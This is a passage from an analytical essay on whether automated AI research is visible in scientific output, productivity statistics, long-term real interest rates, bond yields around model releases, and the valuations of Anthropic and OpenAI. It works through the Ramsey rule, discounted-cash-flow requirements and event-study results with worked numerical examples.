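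The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November, after the period that the October report covers. AI could also be contributing a great deal to each new model without speeding up progress, if improvements are getting harder to find. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking for a company whose investors worry about its AI spending. Still, the measurements cannot rule out a speed-up of about 30%, which would matter if it continued to grow.

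Other measures do show AI improving faster. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks that models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Anthropic does not separate the effect of automated research from that of budgets and chip supply, which grew over the same years. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but cautions that its computing power also grew significantly.

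Events at OpenAI in August suggest that chips are a tight constraint on research. The company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and computing power for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run. If so, agents that choose better experiments will add more to progress than agents that propose more of them.

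### Mathematics, proteins and other sciences

Scientists in other fields mostly use AI as an assistant. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

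The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, so METR's warning about programmers may apply to them too. The backlogs are hard to interpret because extra ideas can help a scientist with the same laboratory only if some are better than the old ones and she tests those first. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats checking the expected surge in AI-generated ideas as the most important problem for science funders.

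In pure mathematics, computers can also do the checking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, guiding the approach until the model moved well ahead near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was certified correct a day after its release. A version of 76,000 lines followed five days after the first release.

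The project required no experiments, clinical trials or factories, so faster reasoning shortened all of it. Mathematics is therefore a good guide to what AI can work out, but a poor one to how fast the economy will change. The proof makes certain many results that mathematicians had long ago derived by assuming the hypothesis was true, but it does not give manufacturers a cheaper way to make anything.

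OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general-purpose models that use reasoning and code to design new proteins, a task usually done by specialised biology models. For each of the five chosen targets, some proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding. Specialised models helped supply sequences and select candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

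Biologists still have to make and test the proteins to find out which ones bind. A laboratory that can test 100 designs a month would find about 11 that do. If AI supplied 1,000 designs of the same quality, the laboratory would still find about 11 a month. If AI raised the success rate to 22%, the laboratory would find twice as many with no extra equipment. Progress in such fields therefore depends much more on whether AI can predict which ideas will work than on how many it can produce. Binding to a target is also an early step towards a medicine, and the later steps include trials in people.

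According to TechFeed, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Scientist can now plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write papers. It worked on its own in computer science and alongside people in biology, while people led the work in materials science. In one materials science experiment, the system produced a recipe for making a two-dimensional material without the usual hazardous etching, but it needed 25 rounds of human feedback, and researchers have yet to confirm the material's atomic structure. In another, it produced three kinds of semiconductor film on the first attempt.

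It is harder to say whether AI has raised the output of a whole scientific field. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that AI tools increase the impact of individual scientists but narrow the range of subjects science covers. Adding up individual gains could therefore overstate the gain to science, because scientists working on the same subjects are more likely to duplicate each other's discoveries. Evidence from company laboratories is weaker still. Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a much-discussed study of AI and scientific discovery in 2024, but MIT later said it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

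### Productivity statistics and data centres

Automated research has not clearly affected the productivity statistics. US total factor productivity grew 0.8% in 2025, the latest full year with data, which is about the same as the yearly average since 1988 that Epoch AI's estimates imply. The 2025 figure is too early to show the effects of the most recent changes, since Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research until the spring of 2026.

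Even a large gain for scientists would be hard to distinguish in productivity statistics from revisions, recessions and ordinary variation from year to year. If every researcher in the country saved seven hours of a 40-hour week and spent them on equally useful research, they would do in 33 hours what used to take 40, and research would speed up by about 21%. Epoch AI estimates that R&D adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, so the extra research would add less than 0.1 points, and the effect of publicly funded research would take years to arrive.

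To credit automated research for a sudden rise in productivity, economists would have to trace the gain to products or methods that AI helped to discover. Office workers who use AI to write reports faster can also raise output, without anyone making a discovery. This kind of everyday use could explain all of the effects that some reviewers of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios already saw in the data.

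Building data centres makes the figures harder to interpret. Gross domestic product (GDP) includes spending on new buildings and equipment when companies build or install them, whether or not the investment later pays off. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, of which $6 billion goes on imported chips and $4 billion on American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the $6 billion of imports because other countries produced the chips. GDP rises by $4 billion, or by less if the builders would otherwise have worked on something else.

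Once a data centre is running, it can also raise output per hour of work without any improvement in technology. In an economy where capital accounts for 40% of costs, a 5% increase in the capital stock raises output by about 0.4 × 5% = 2% if hours and technology stay the same. Output per hour also rises by 2%, but total factor productivity (TFP) does not change, because the extra capital explains the whole increase. TFP is therefore a better measure than output per hour of whether research is improving technology.

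Measured TFP growth can temporarily understate the true rate of improvement when employees spend months reorganising their work around AI, because their hours count as an input immediately while most of the benefit comes later. TFP can also rise for reasons unrelated to technology, such as when factories use their existing machines more intensively during a boom.

The national accounts also do not directly measure gains in research productivity at the AI companies themselves. They treat R&D as an investment, but statisticians generally value a company's in-house research at what it cost. If Anthropic made twice as many discoveries next year with the same staff and computing bill, its research would contribute the same dollar amount to GDP. The extra discoveries would add to GDP only as the company sold better products or its customers used them to produce more.

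## What long-term interest rates say

Productivity statistics can show a boom only after it begins, but long-term interest rates should move as soon as investors expect one. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023, revised 2026) uses this difference to infer what investors think about AI. As described earlier, people who expect to be much richer, or dead, save less, which raises real interest rates. Long-term real rates are not unusually high, which suggests that investors do not expect transformative AI soon, though they could be badly wrong.

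The paper covers a good outcome, in which AI pushes world growth above 30% a year, and a bad one, in which AI causes human extinction. The prospect of either would raise real interest rates, so an observer can use rates to judge whether investors expect AI this powerful without knowing which outcome they expect.

### From expected growth to interest rates

The size of the effect depends on how much people value an extra dollar now compared with an extra dollar later. Economists usually summarise this in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

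r = ρ + γ × g,

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term ρ is time preference, which is how much people prefer having things sooner. The term γ is their aversion to uneven consumption, or how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Chow and colleagues' own example has growth of 30% and a real rate of 31%.

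Suppose someone spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $110,000 next year. With γ = 1, a dollar next year is worth about 9% less to them than a dollar today, and impatience lowers its value by another 1%. They will lend a dollar only if they get back about $1.11. At an interest rate of 3%, they would rather borrow. But if everyone expects the same boom, nobody will lend at 3%, so the rate has to rise to about 11%.

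The risk of extinction raises real interest rates by raising ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. A 2% chance each year that humanity will end adds about two percentage points to ρ, and therefore to the real rate, even if people expect no growth.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people save more as a precaution. The version of the formula that includes uncertainty subtracts half of γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the real rate is two points lower. That is small compared with the effect of a boom. With the same γ, raising growth from 2% to 10% adds 16 points to the real rate, and the standard deviation would have to be about 28 points to cancel this out.

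### How well the link holds in practice

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and ten-year real interest rates in 89 countries. They used ten-year forecasts that Consensus Economics, a company that surveys professional forecasters, collected over 30 years. For real interest rates, they used the yields on inflation-linked bonds where a country had them. Elsewhere they subtracted the forecasters' expected inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. They also adjusted for the risk that a government would default.

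When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. Earlier studies had often found a weak or negative relationship, but many estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be badly out of date when inflation is changing quickly. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth also tended to be faster in the 10 to 20 years after real rates were higher.

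These results are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. To limit the influence of outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. An AI boom that raised expected growth to 10% would be a change of about eight points, far outside that range. If the average estimate still held, such a boom would raise real rates by about four points instead of the eight given by the formula with γ = 1, which investors would still easily notice.

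The evidence on how the fear of death affects saving and investment comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Expecting extinction could have a stronger effect than expecting an early death, because people who expect to die young may still save for their children. But the people in these studies knew far more about their own risk than an investor can know about the risk from AI.

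Growth does not always make an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth takes different forms, which matters if much of it comes from new products. If AI led to an expensive treatment that added 20 healthy years to a person's life, people who expected to be able to buy it in 2045 would have a strong reason to save, even if they also expected to be much richer by then. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable however much consumption grows. The same could happen if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours', since a boom that lifted everyone equally would leave them no more satisfied. The risk of extinction would raise interest rates in both cases.

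### Real yields in 2026

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's claim that long-term real rates are low is harder to defend now than when they first made it. The ten-year US real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 2 December 2026 it had risen to 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

The yield on 30-year TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, has also increased. It averaged 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). In August it reached about 3%, close to an 18-year high, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. On 23 November it was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site Aktiencheck.

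A yield of 3.19% is high by recent standards but far below 11%. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, it corresponds to ordinary growth of about 2.2% a year for the next 30 years. Ten-year TIPS yields reached a record 4.41% in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom.

A 30-year yield covers both the near and the distant future, so a boom that investors expect only later could be hard to see in it. Comparing bonds of different lengths helps check for one. On the same day in November, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.78%. Together, the ten-year and 30-year yields imply a real rate of about 3.4% a year for the 20 years starting in 2036, which corresponds to growth of 2.4% under the formula. The calculation is approximate because TIPS yields also include compensation for the risk of holding long bonds and for TIPS being harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds. Removing that compensation would lower the implied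 growth rate.

### Why a yield can hide a possible boom

Investors certain of a boom would demand far more than 3.19%, but those who thought a boom was merely possible might not. This is because the price of a safe bond is the average of its discount factors, which are what a future dollar is worth today in each possible future. The yield is calculated from that average price, so it is not the average of the interest rates in those futures.

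Suppose that investors see a 20% chance of a boom in which real interest rates are 8% for the next 30 years, and an 80% chance that they will be 2%. In the boom, a dollar in 30 years is worth 1/1.08^30, or about 10 cents today. Otherwise it is worth 1/1.02^30, or about 55 cents. A bond that pays one dollar in 30 years therefore costs

0.2 × $0.099 + 0.8 × $0.552 = $0.462.

At that price the bond yields 2.6% a year. This is below the 3.2% average of the two interest rates because the bond would be worth so little in a boom that the boom scenario has little influence on the price.

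| Chance of the boom | Average of the two interest rates | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Making the boom more extreme hardly changes the yield. If the bond were worthless in the boom, or if the 20% were the chance of human extinction within 30 years, the yield would still be only 2.8%. If the boom took ten years to begin, the yield would be 2.5%.

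The same calculation can be reversed to estimate, from the November yield of 3.19%, how likely investors think the boom is. If the real rate without a boom would be 2%, the implied chance is 36%. If it would be 3%, the implied chance is only 7%. Nobody can observe what the rate without a boom would be. The argument of Chow and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that investors do not think explosive growth is nearly certain, but it cannot show whether they give it a probability of 5% or 30%.

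### Whose income rises

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person, but some people would gain much more from automation than others, and interest rates depend most on the people deciding whether to buy safe bonds. The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models of this, and they give opposite results.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces human labour and workers' former income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of those systems depends on its wealth when they arrive. Households therefore want to own as much capital as possible beforehand, and they accept a lower return on it because it also brings them a larger share of the AI systems. To attract lenders, borrowers must make up for that added benefit by paying much higher interest. In the main scenarios, one-year interest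 rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect a household's share.

In the model, interest rates rise before the technology arrives, so one can check the prediction now. In early December 2026 the two-year US Treasury yield was only 4.86% before subtracting inflation. Either investors do not expect such a technology on the timelines Maresca took from AI forecasts, or they do not think their present wealth will determine their share of it.

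Maresca's second model appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this happens because AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds may see little of the gain and may earn less from their work.

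A boom and a low interest rate can coexist. Suppose that workers account for 60% of consumption and owners of capital for 40%. AI reduces workers' consumption by 1% a year and increases owners' by 29%. Total consumption at first grows by 0.6 × (−1%) + 0.4 × 29% = 11% a year. If workers are the ones buying safe bonds, the Ramsey rule for them gives a real rate of 1% − 1% = 0%.

This works only if something stops the owners from borrowing. At an interest rate of zero, owners who expected to be 29% richer next year would want to borrow huge sums from the workers, and their demand would push the rate back up. Limits on borrowing could prevent this, and so could the risk of losing everything if their AI investments failed. Chow and colleagues also looked at models in which people cannot insure against risks to their own income. Faster growth usually still raised real rates in those models, but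 the size of the effect depended on how closely the income of the keenest savers followed the income of the economy as a whole.

### Government debt, data centres and the central bank

Interest rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to people's expectations of their future wealth. The US government is running a deficit of about 6% of GDP, or $1.9 trillion, in 2026, and it has to persuade investors to buy the extra bonds. The economist Laubach estimated in 2009 that each percentage-point increase in the projected deficit as a share of GDP raises long-term real rates by about a quarter of a point.

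AI companies are competing for the same money. Robertson reports that technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimates that bonds issued to pay for AI have an effect similar to increasing the supply of long-term Treasury bonds by more than 10%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*.

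This borrowing makes high yields ambiguous evidence about automated research. It reflects what companies expect to earn, not how fast they expect the economy to grow, and it would raise yields during construction even if the data centres later lost money. But a Reuters columnist argues that a long-term surge in productivity is also raising estimates of the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If so, part of the rise in 2026 is the effect that Chow and colleagues predicted.

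*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) compares ordinary ten-year Treasury yields with TIPS yields from late February to September 2026 and finds that most of the rise was in real rates rather than expected inflation. But the central bank can also move real rates. In four trading days in November, the ten-year real yield jumped from 2.66% to 2.91%. Beliefs about automated research are unlikely to have changed that much in four days, and an earlier Aktiencheck article, also headed *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes the jump to investors expecting the Federal Reserve to raise its policy rate further.

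Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to separate some of these causes. They studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They estimated it in four ways from bond prices, adjusting for the extra return investors want for holding long bonds. All four estimates rose about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to 2025.

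Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes in the natural rate within a day of important news. The changes near 52 announcements about government budgets added up to about a fifth of the total increase. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI model releases, and meetings of the Federal Reserve's policy committee explained none of the rise. They call the increase a puzzle. Most of it had happened by the end of 2023, and their data stop in September 2025, so they don't cover the further rise in 2026.

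### What happens to yields when AI companies release models

Andrews and Farboodi also use the dates of AI news, but look at longer periods. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. If investors learn about the future of AI from a release, long-term bond prices should change around that time. Government debt and central bank policy affect this method less, as long as news about them does not regularly coincide with the releases.

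US Treasury yields fell around AI model releases, on average by more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. Real yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell too. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

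Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases into good and bad news using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. They used its forecasts of when a single AI system will first succeed at a demanding list of tests, including passing for a human in conversation and controlling a robot. They counted a release as good news about the pace of AI progress if the median forecast moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the forecast moved later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 good-news releases, while the changes around the 13 bad-news releases were small and could easily have been chance.

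Thirty releases is a small sample, and many other things moved bond markets in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests. In one, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counted how often yields moved as much. In the other, they kept the dates and shifted the series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. The p-values are corrected for testing many bonds at once.

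| Releases | Test | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with good news | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with bad news | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

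The result for all releases together is significant at the usual 0.05 level in only one of four tests. The fall lasting six weeks is not statistically significant after the correction. The test with shifted yields must also omit releases after early July 2025, which makes it less likely to detect an effect. The result for good news is much stronger. In the shorter period, yields also fell more around releases that moved the Metaculus forecast further towards an early date.

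Leaving out any single date made little difference to the estimates. This includes 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors had other reasons to buy safe bonds. When some combinations of two or three dates were left out, the result was no longer statistically significant, but yields still fell. The effect at longer maturities remained after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

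The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the overall change in yields. If each of 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by ten basis points, the total fall would have been three percentage points. The figures in *US-Anleihen* suggest that the ten-year real yield was about 1.8% in November 2025, slightly above its level at the end of 2022. So either the falls faded after six weeks, or other forces pushed yields up by about three percentage points over the same period, or the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

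Christensen and Rudebusch's results are more consistent with a small effect. They used almost the same list of releases but found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over 26 dates, or about one basis point per release. Their three-day windows would miss any decline that began two weeks earlier. Longer windows would catch such a decline but also pick up more unrelated news.

### What a fall in yields reveals about growth

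When the yield on a safe bond falls, investors are valuing a future dollar more highly. Under the Ramsey rule, that would mean they had become more pessimistic about growth. When Andrews and Farboodi published an earlier version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, the blog Marginal Revolution answered the title's question with "No". The July 2026 version concludes nearly the opposite, that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. Both interpretations are compatible with lower yields.

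The pessimistic interpretation requires very large changes in investors' beliefs. With a risk aversion coefficient of two, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases this adds up to 1.47 points, enough to cut expected growth from 2% to about 0.5%. It would be strange if investors had become that pessimistic about the economy while AI was improving faster than forecasters expected.

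Alternatively, investors might have decided that extinction, or a world so rich that money had no use, was less likely. The yearly probability of such an outcome would have had to fall by 2.93 percentage points over the 30 releases, so it must have started at 2.93% or higher, which implies at least a 59% chance over 30 years. Few investors can have believed that in November 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the price of ordinary long-term Treasury bonds rose relative to TIPS. Both would be worthless in such a future, so a change in its probability alone would not have affected their relative price.

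Other explanations are consistent with investors expecting faster growth, including Maresca's second model and one from the economist Ricardo Caballero (2026). Caballero starts from the fact that wealthy households save a larger share of their income. When AI raises the value of their investments, they save more and look for safe places to put the money, which lowers interest rates. Lower rates then support high share prices and more investment in AI. In this account, everyone could become richer, including the people who buy bonds.

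Both explanations depend on good AI news making shareholders wealthier. But around the releases, the S&P 500 index of large American companies and the share price of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, moved about as they usually do. This is evidence against both explanations, unless the gains went to investors in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which neither measure includes.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron (2026) suggest that AI makes government debt safer. If US government debt starts at 100% of GDP and grows no faster than inflation, 15 years of 2% economic growth would reduce it to 74% of GDP, while 4.7% growth would reduce it to 50%. Investors who came to expect faster growth would worry less about the government's finances and accept a lower yield. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, PIMCO, a large bond investor, similarly thinks AI could lower neutral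 rates for some years by improving expectations about government budgets and making people save more as a precaution, even if it raises growth in the longer run.

Andrews and Farboodi's data offer little support for either part of this explanation. The cost of insuring US government debt against default mostly followed its usual pattern, when it should have fallen if investors had come to see the debt as safer. Corporate bond yields also fell, so the decline was not specific to government debt. Andrews and Farboodi also estimate that changes in uncertainty about future consumption, which would affect precautionary saving, contributed very little to the fall in yields.

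None of these explanations shows why bad news about AI failed to push yields up. After such news, investors may have expected the technology later but felt more confident that it would eventually arrive. Metaculus also publishes a forecast of the probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. That probability still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases that moved the main forecast later, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news releases.

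In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed AI models and rose around the release of open ones. A closed model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on the company's own computers, while anyone can download the weights of an open model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep their best models closed, while others, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek during this period, release theirs openly.

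This contrast is what one would expect if the distribution of the gains mattered. The owner of a closed model can charge for using it, so more of the benefit goes to shareholders. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should pass more of the benefit on to ordinary households, including those that buy safe bonds. Households that expect to be richer have less reason to save, and the Ramsey rule then works as Chow and colleagues described. However, Andrews and Farboodi's results changed little when they added Meta and DeepSeek to their list of companies, so the contrast may not be large enough to change the overall average.

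If the explanation is right, the same expected growth could raise or lower interest rates depending on who receives the income. A small change in yields would then be poor evidence that investors expect little from AI. In a model by Wachter and Wachter (2026), even the fast growth implied by technology companies' spending raises the risk-free interest rate only slightly. Someone confident of a much larger rise could still try to profit by borrowing at today's long-term rates, though most people would find it hard to do so on a large scale.

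## What share prices and company valuations say

Share prices, unlike the prices of safe bonds, depend directly on company profits. But they reflect how much investors expect the technology to produce, how much of that they expect its makers to keep, and how heavily they discount future profits, so a high price could come from any of the three.

In the simplest case, a company earns the same profit every year and pays all of it to shareholders. Its shares are then worth

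value = yearly profit / required return,

where the required return is what investors want to earn each year for holding them.

Share prices can stay flat even when a new technology greatly increases output. Suppose the technology's makers earn $50 billion a year and investors require a 5% return, so the companies are worth $1 trillion. The technology then adds $3 trillion a year to output, roughly a tenth of US GDP. Competition forces the makers to pass on all but 2% of the gain, or $60 billion, so their profits rise to $110 billion. If the boom also raises the required return to 11%, the companies are worth $110 billion / 0.11, which is still $1 trillion. If the makers had kept 10% of the gain, their shares would have more than tripled.

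Faster growth can make shares cheaper relative to profits. When profits grow at a rate g, the share price equals profit / (required return − g). Under the Ramsey rule with ρ = 1% and γ = 2, if profits and the economy both grow 2% a year, the required return is 5% and shares sell for about 33 times yearly profit. If both grow 10% a year, the required return is 21% and shares sell for only about 9 times profit. So when a company's shares are expensive relative to its profits, investors usually expect it to outgrow the economy.

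### How much innovators keep

The 2% in the example is close to a well-known estimate of value capture, the share of a technology's benefits that its makers keep as profit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations since 1948. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

David Teece argued in 1986 that profits often go to the firms that control what an invention needs to reach the market, such as factories or distribution networks. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which charged about 16% on those sales. Computing costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to finanzen.at's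 *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). Customers can also build their own models, as the robot maker Figure did when it stopped using OpenAI's.

Competition and more efficient tools can pass gains to customers quickly. On Vercel, a cloud platform, the volume of text that OpenAI's models processed nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but its value at published prices rose by only about 15%.

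Nordhaus's figure is an average over many kinds of innovation, and AI companies could do better. Advanced models need enormous computing power, which keeps most potential rivals out. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Is a Must-Own Stock* (2026) argues that if one or two companies dominate, the possible profits are almost impossible to overstate. An investor who believes this could pay a very high price for Anthropic while expecting much less from AI in general than the price implies.

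### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's valuation

Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares when it joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It sold them at $83 each. They closed that day at $97.17, as Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports. They then fell as low as $73.85 within seven sessions and reached a record close of $126 on 4 December.

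At $126 a share, Anthropic is worth about $1.66 trillion according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), an article on Aktiencheck, and $2.26 trillion according to finanzen.at. The higher figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

OpenAI, which is still private, raised $15 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. That was 47% above its March valuation but below the $1.4 trillion it had sought. In early December, Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* said the company was still trying to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The figure for OpenAI's operating loss, from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку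 в $1,25 трлн*, excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, December 2026 | $1.66 trillion, or $2.26 trillion fully diluted | $1.25 trillion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Latest revenue at a yearly rate | $81 billion (October) | $50 billion (November) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

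Both companies are worth at least 20 times their yearly revenue, so investors expect them to grow a great deal. But short-term movements in these prices are poor evidence about automated research. According to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose by 45.8% in the five sessions to 3 December, before it had reported any quarterly results as a listed company. The long-run prospects of AI did not change nearly that much in a week. Professional analysts also disagree widely, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* lists price targets from $135 to $300.

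On 4 December, investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was about 20% below its internal target. The chip companies Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell around 8%, while Anthropic rose 4.1%. Nvidia had other troubles that week, but the contrast suggests that investors were reconsidering which companies would profit from AI, not just how much AI would produce.

### How much revenue the valuations require

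Peterson works backwards from a company's valuation to the revenue that would justify it. The method adds up all the cash that the company will generate, discounting later cash more heavily:

V = sum over years 1 to 10 of [m(t) × R(t) / (1 + r)^t] + m(10) × R(10) × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)^10].

V is the valuation, R(t) is revenue in year t, and m(t) is the share of revenue left as cash after operating costs, taxes and investment. The required return is r, and g is the growth rate of cash after year ten. The first part of the formula covers the next ten years, and the second covers all later years.

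For OpenAI, Peterson uses the March valuation of $852 billion and starting revenue of $24 billion a year. In the main case, r is 15%, g is 2%, and the cash margin rises in a straight line from −10% to 25%. The equation then balances if revenue grows 49% a year. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue would be $1.32 trillion in year ten, which would leave $330 billion in cash.

Most of the valuation comes from cash generated after year ten. At the end of that year, all future cash would be worth $330 billion × 1.02 / 0.13, or about $2.6 trillion. Discounting that by 15% a year for ten years leaves about $640 billion, or 75% of the valuation. The first ten years account for only about $210 billion, even though revenue grows to about 55 times its starting level.

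For Anthropic, Peterson uses the May valuation of $965 billion and starting revenue of $47 billion. To justify that valuation, revenue would have to reach $1.47 trillion in year ten, with 74% of the value coming after that year. The two companies together would need $2.79 trillion, but the total depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Required return | Final cash margin | Combined revenue needed in year ten |
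|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $0.73 trillion |

An investor who expects revenue of $2.79 trillion and requires a 15% return would pay the same price as one who expects $1.21 trillion and requires 10%. Doubts about the distant future have an even larger effect. If investors count only half of the value after year ten, perhaps because they expect rivals to catch up, the revenue needed to justify the price in the main case rises to $4.56 trillion.

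Peterson compares these totals with a hypothetical $5 trillion in worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2036. OpenAI and Anthropic would need to receive 56% of that spending in the main case, but only 15% with the lower return and higher margin. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it generates between 2026 and 2030. Including this shortfall raises the revenue it would need in the main case from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

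Valuations have risen since the spring. Peterson also tested valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which together require revenue of $5.37 trillion or $1.41 trillion, depending on the case. Adjusted to the December prices, with Anthropic fully diluted, the required revenue is about $5.5 trillion or $1.45 trillion. Both companies now have more revenue than Peterson's starting figures, but doubling those figures lowers the main-case requirement by only 2% to 3%.

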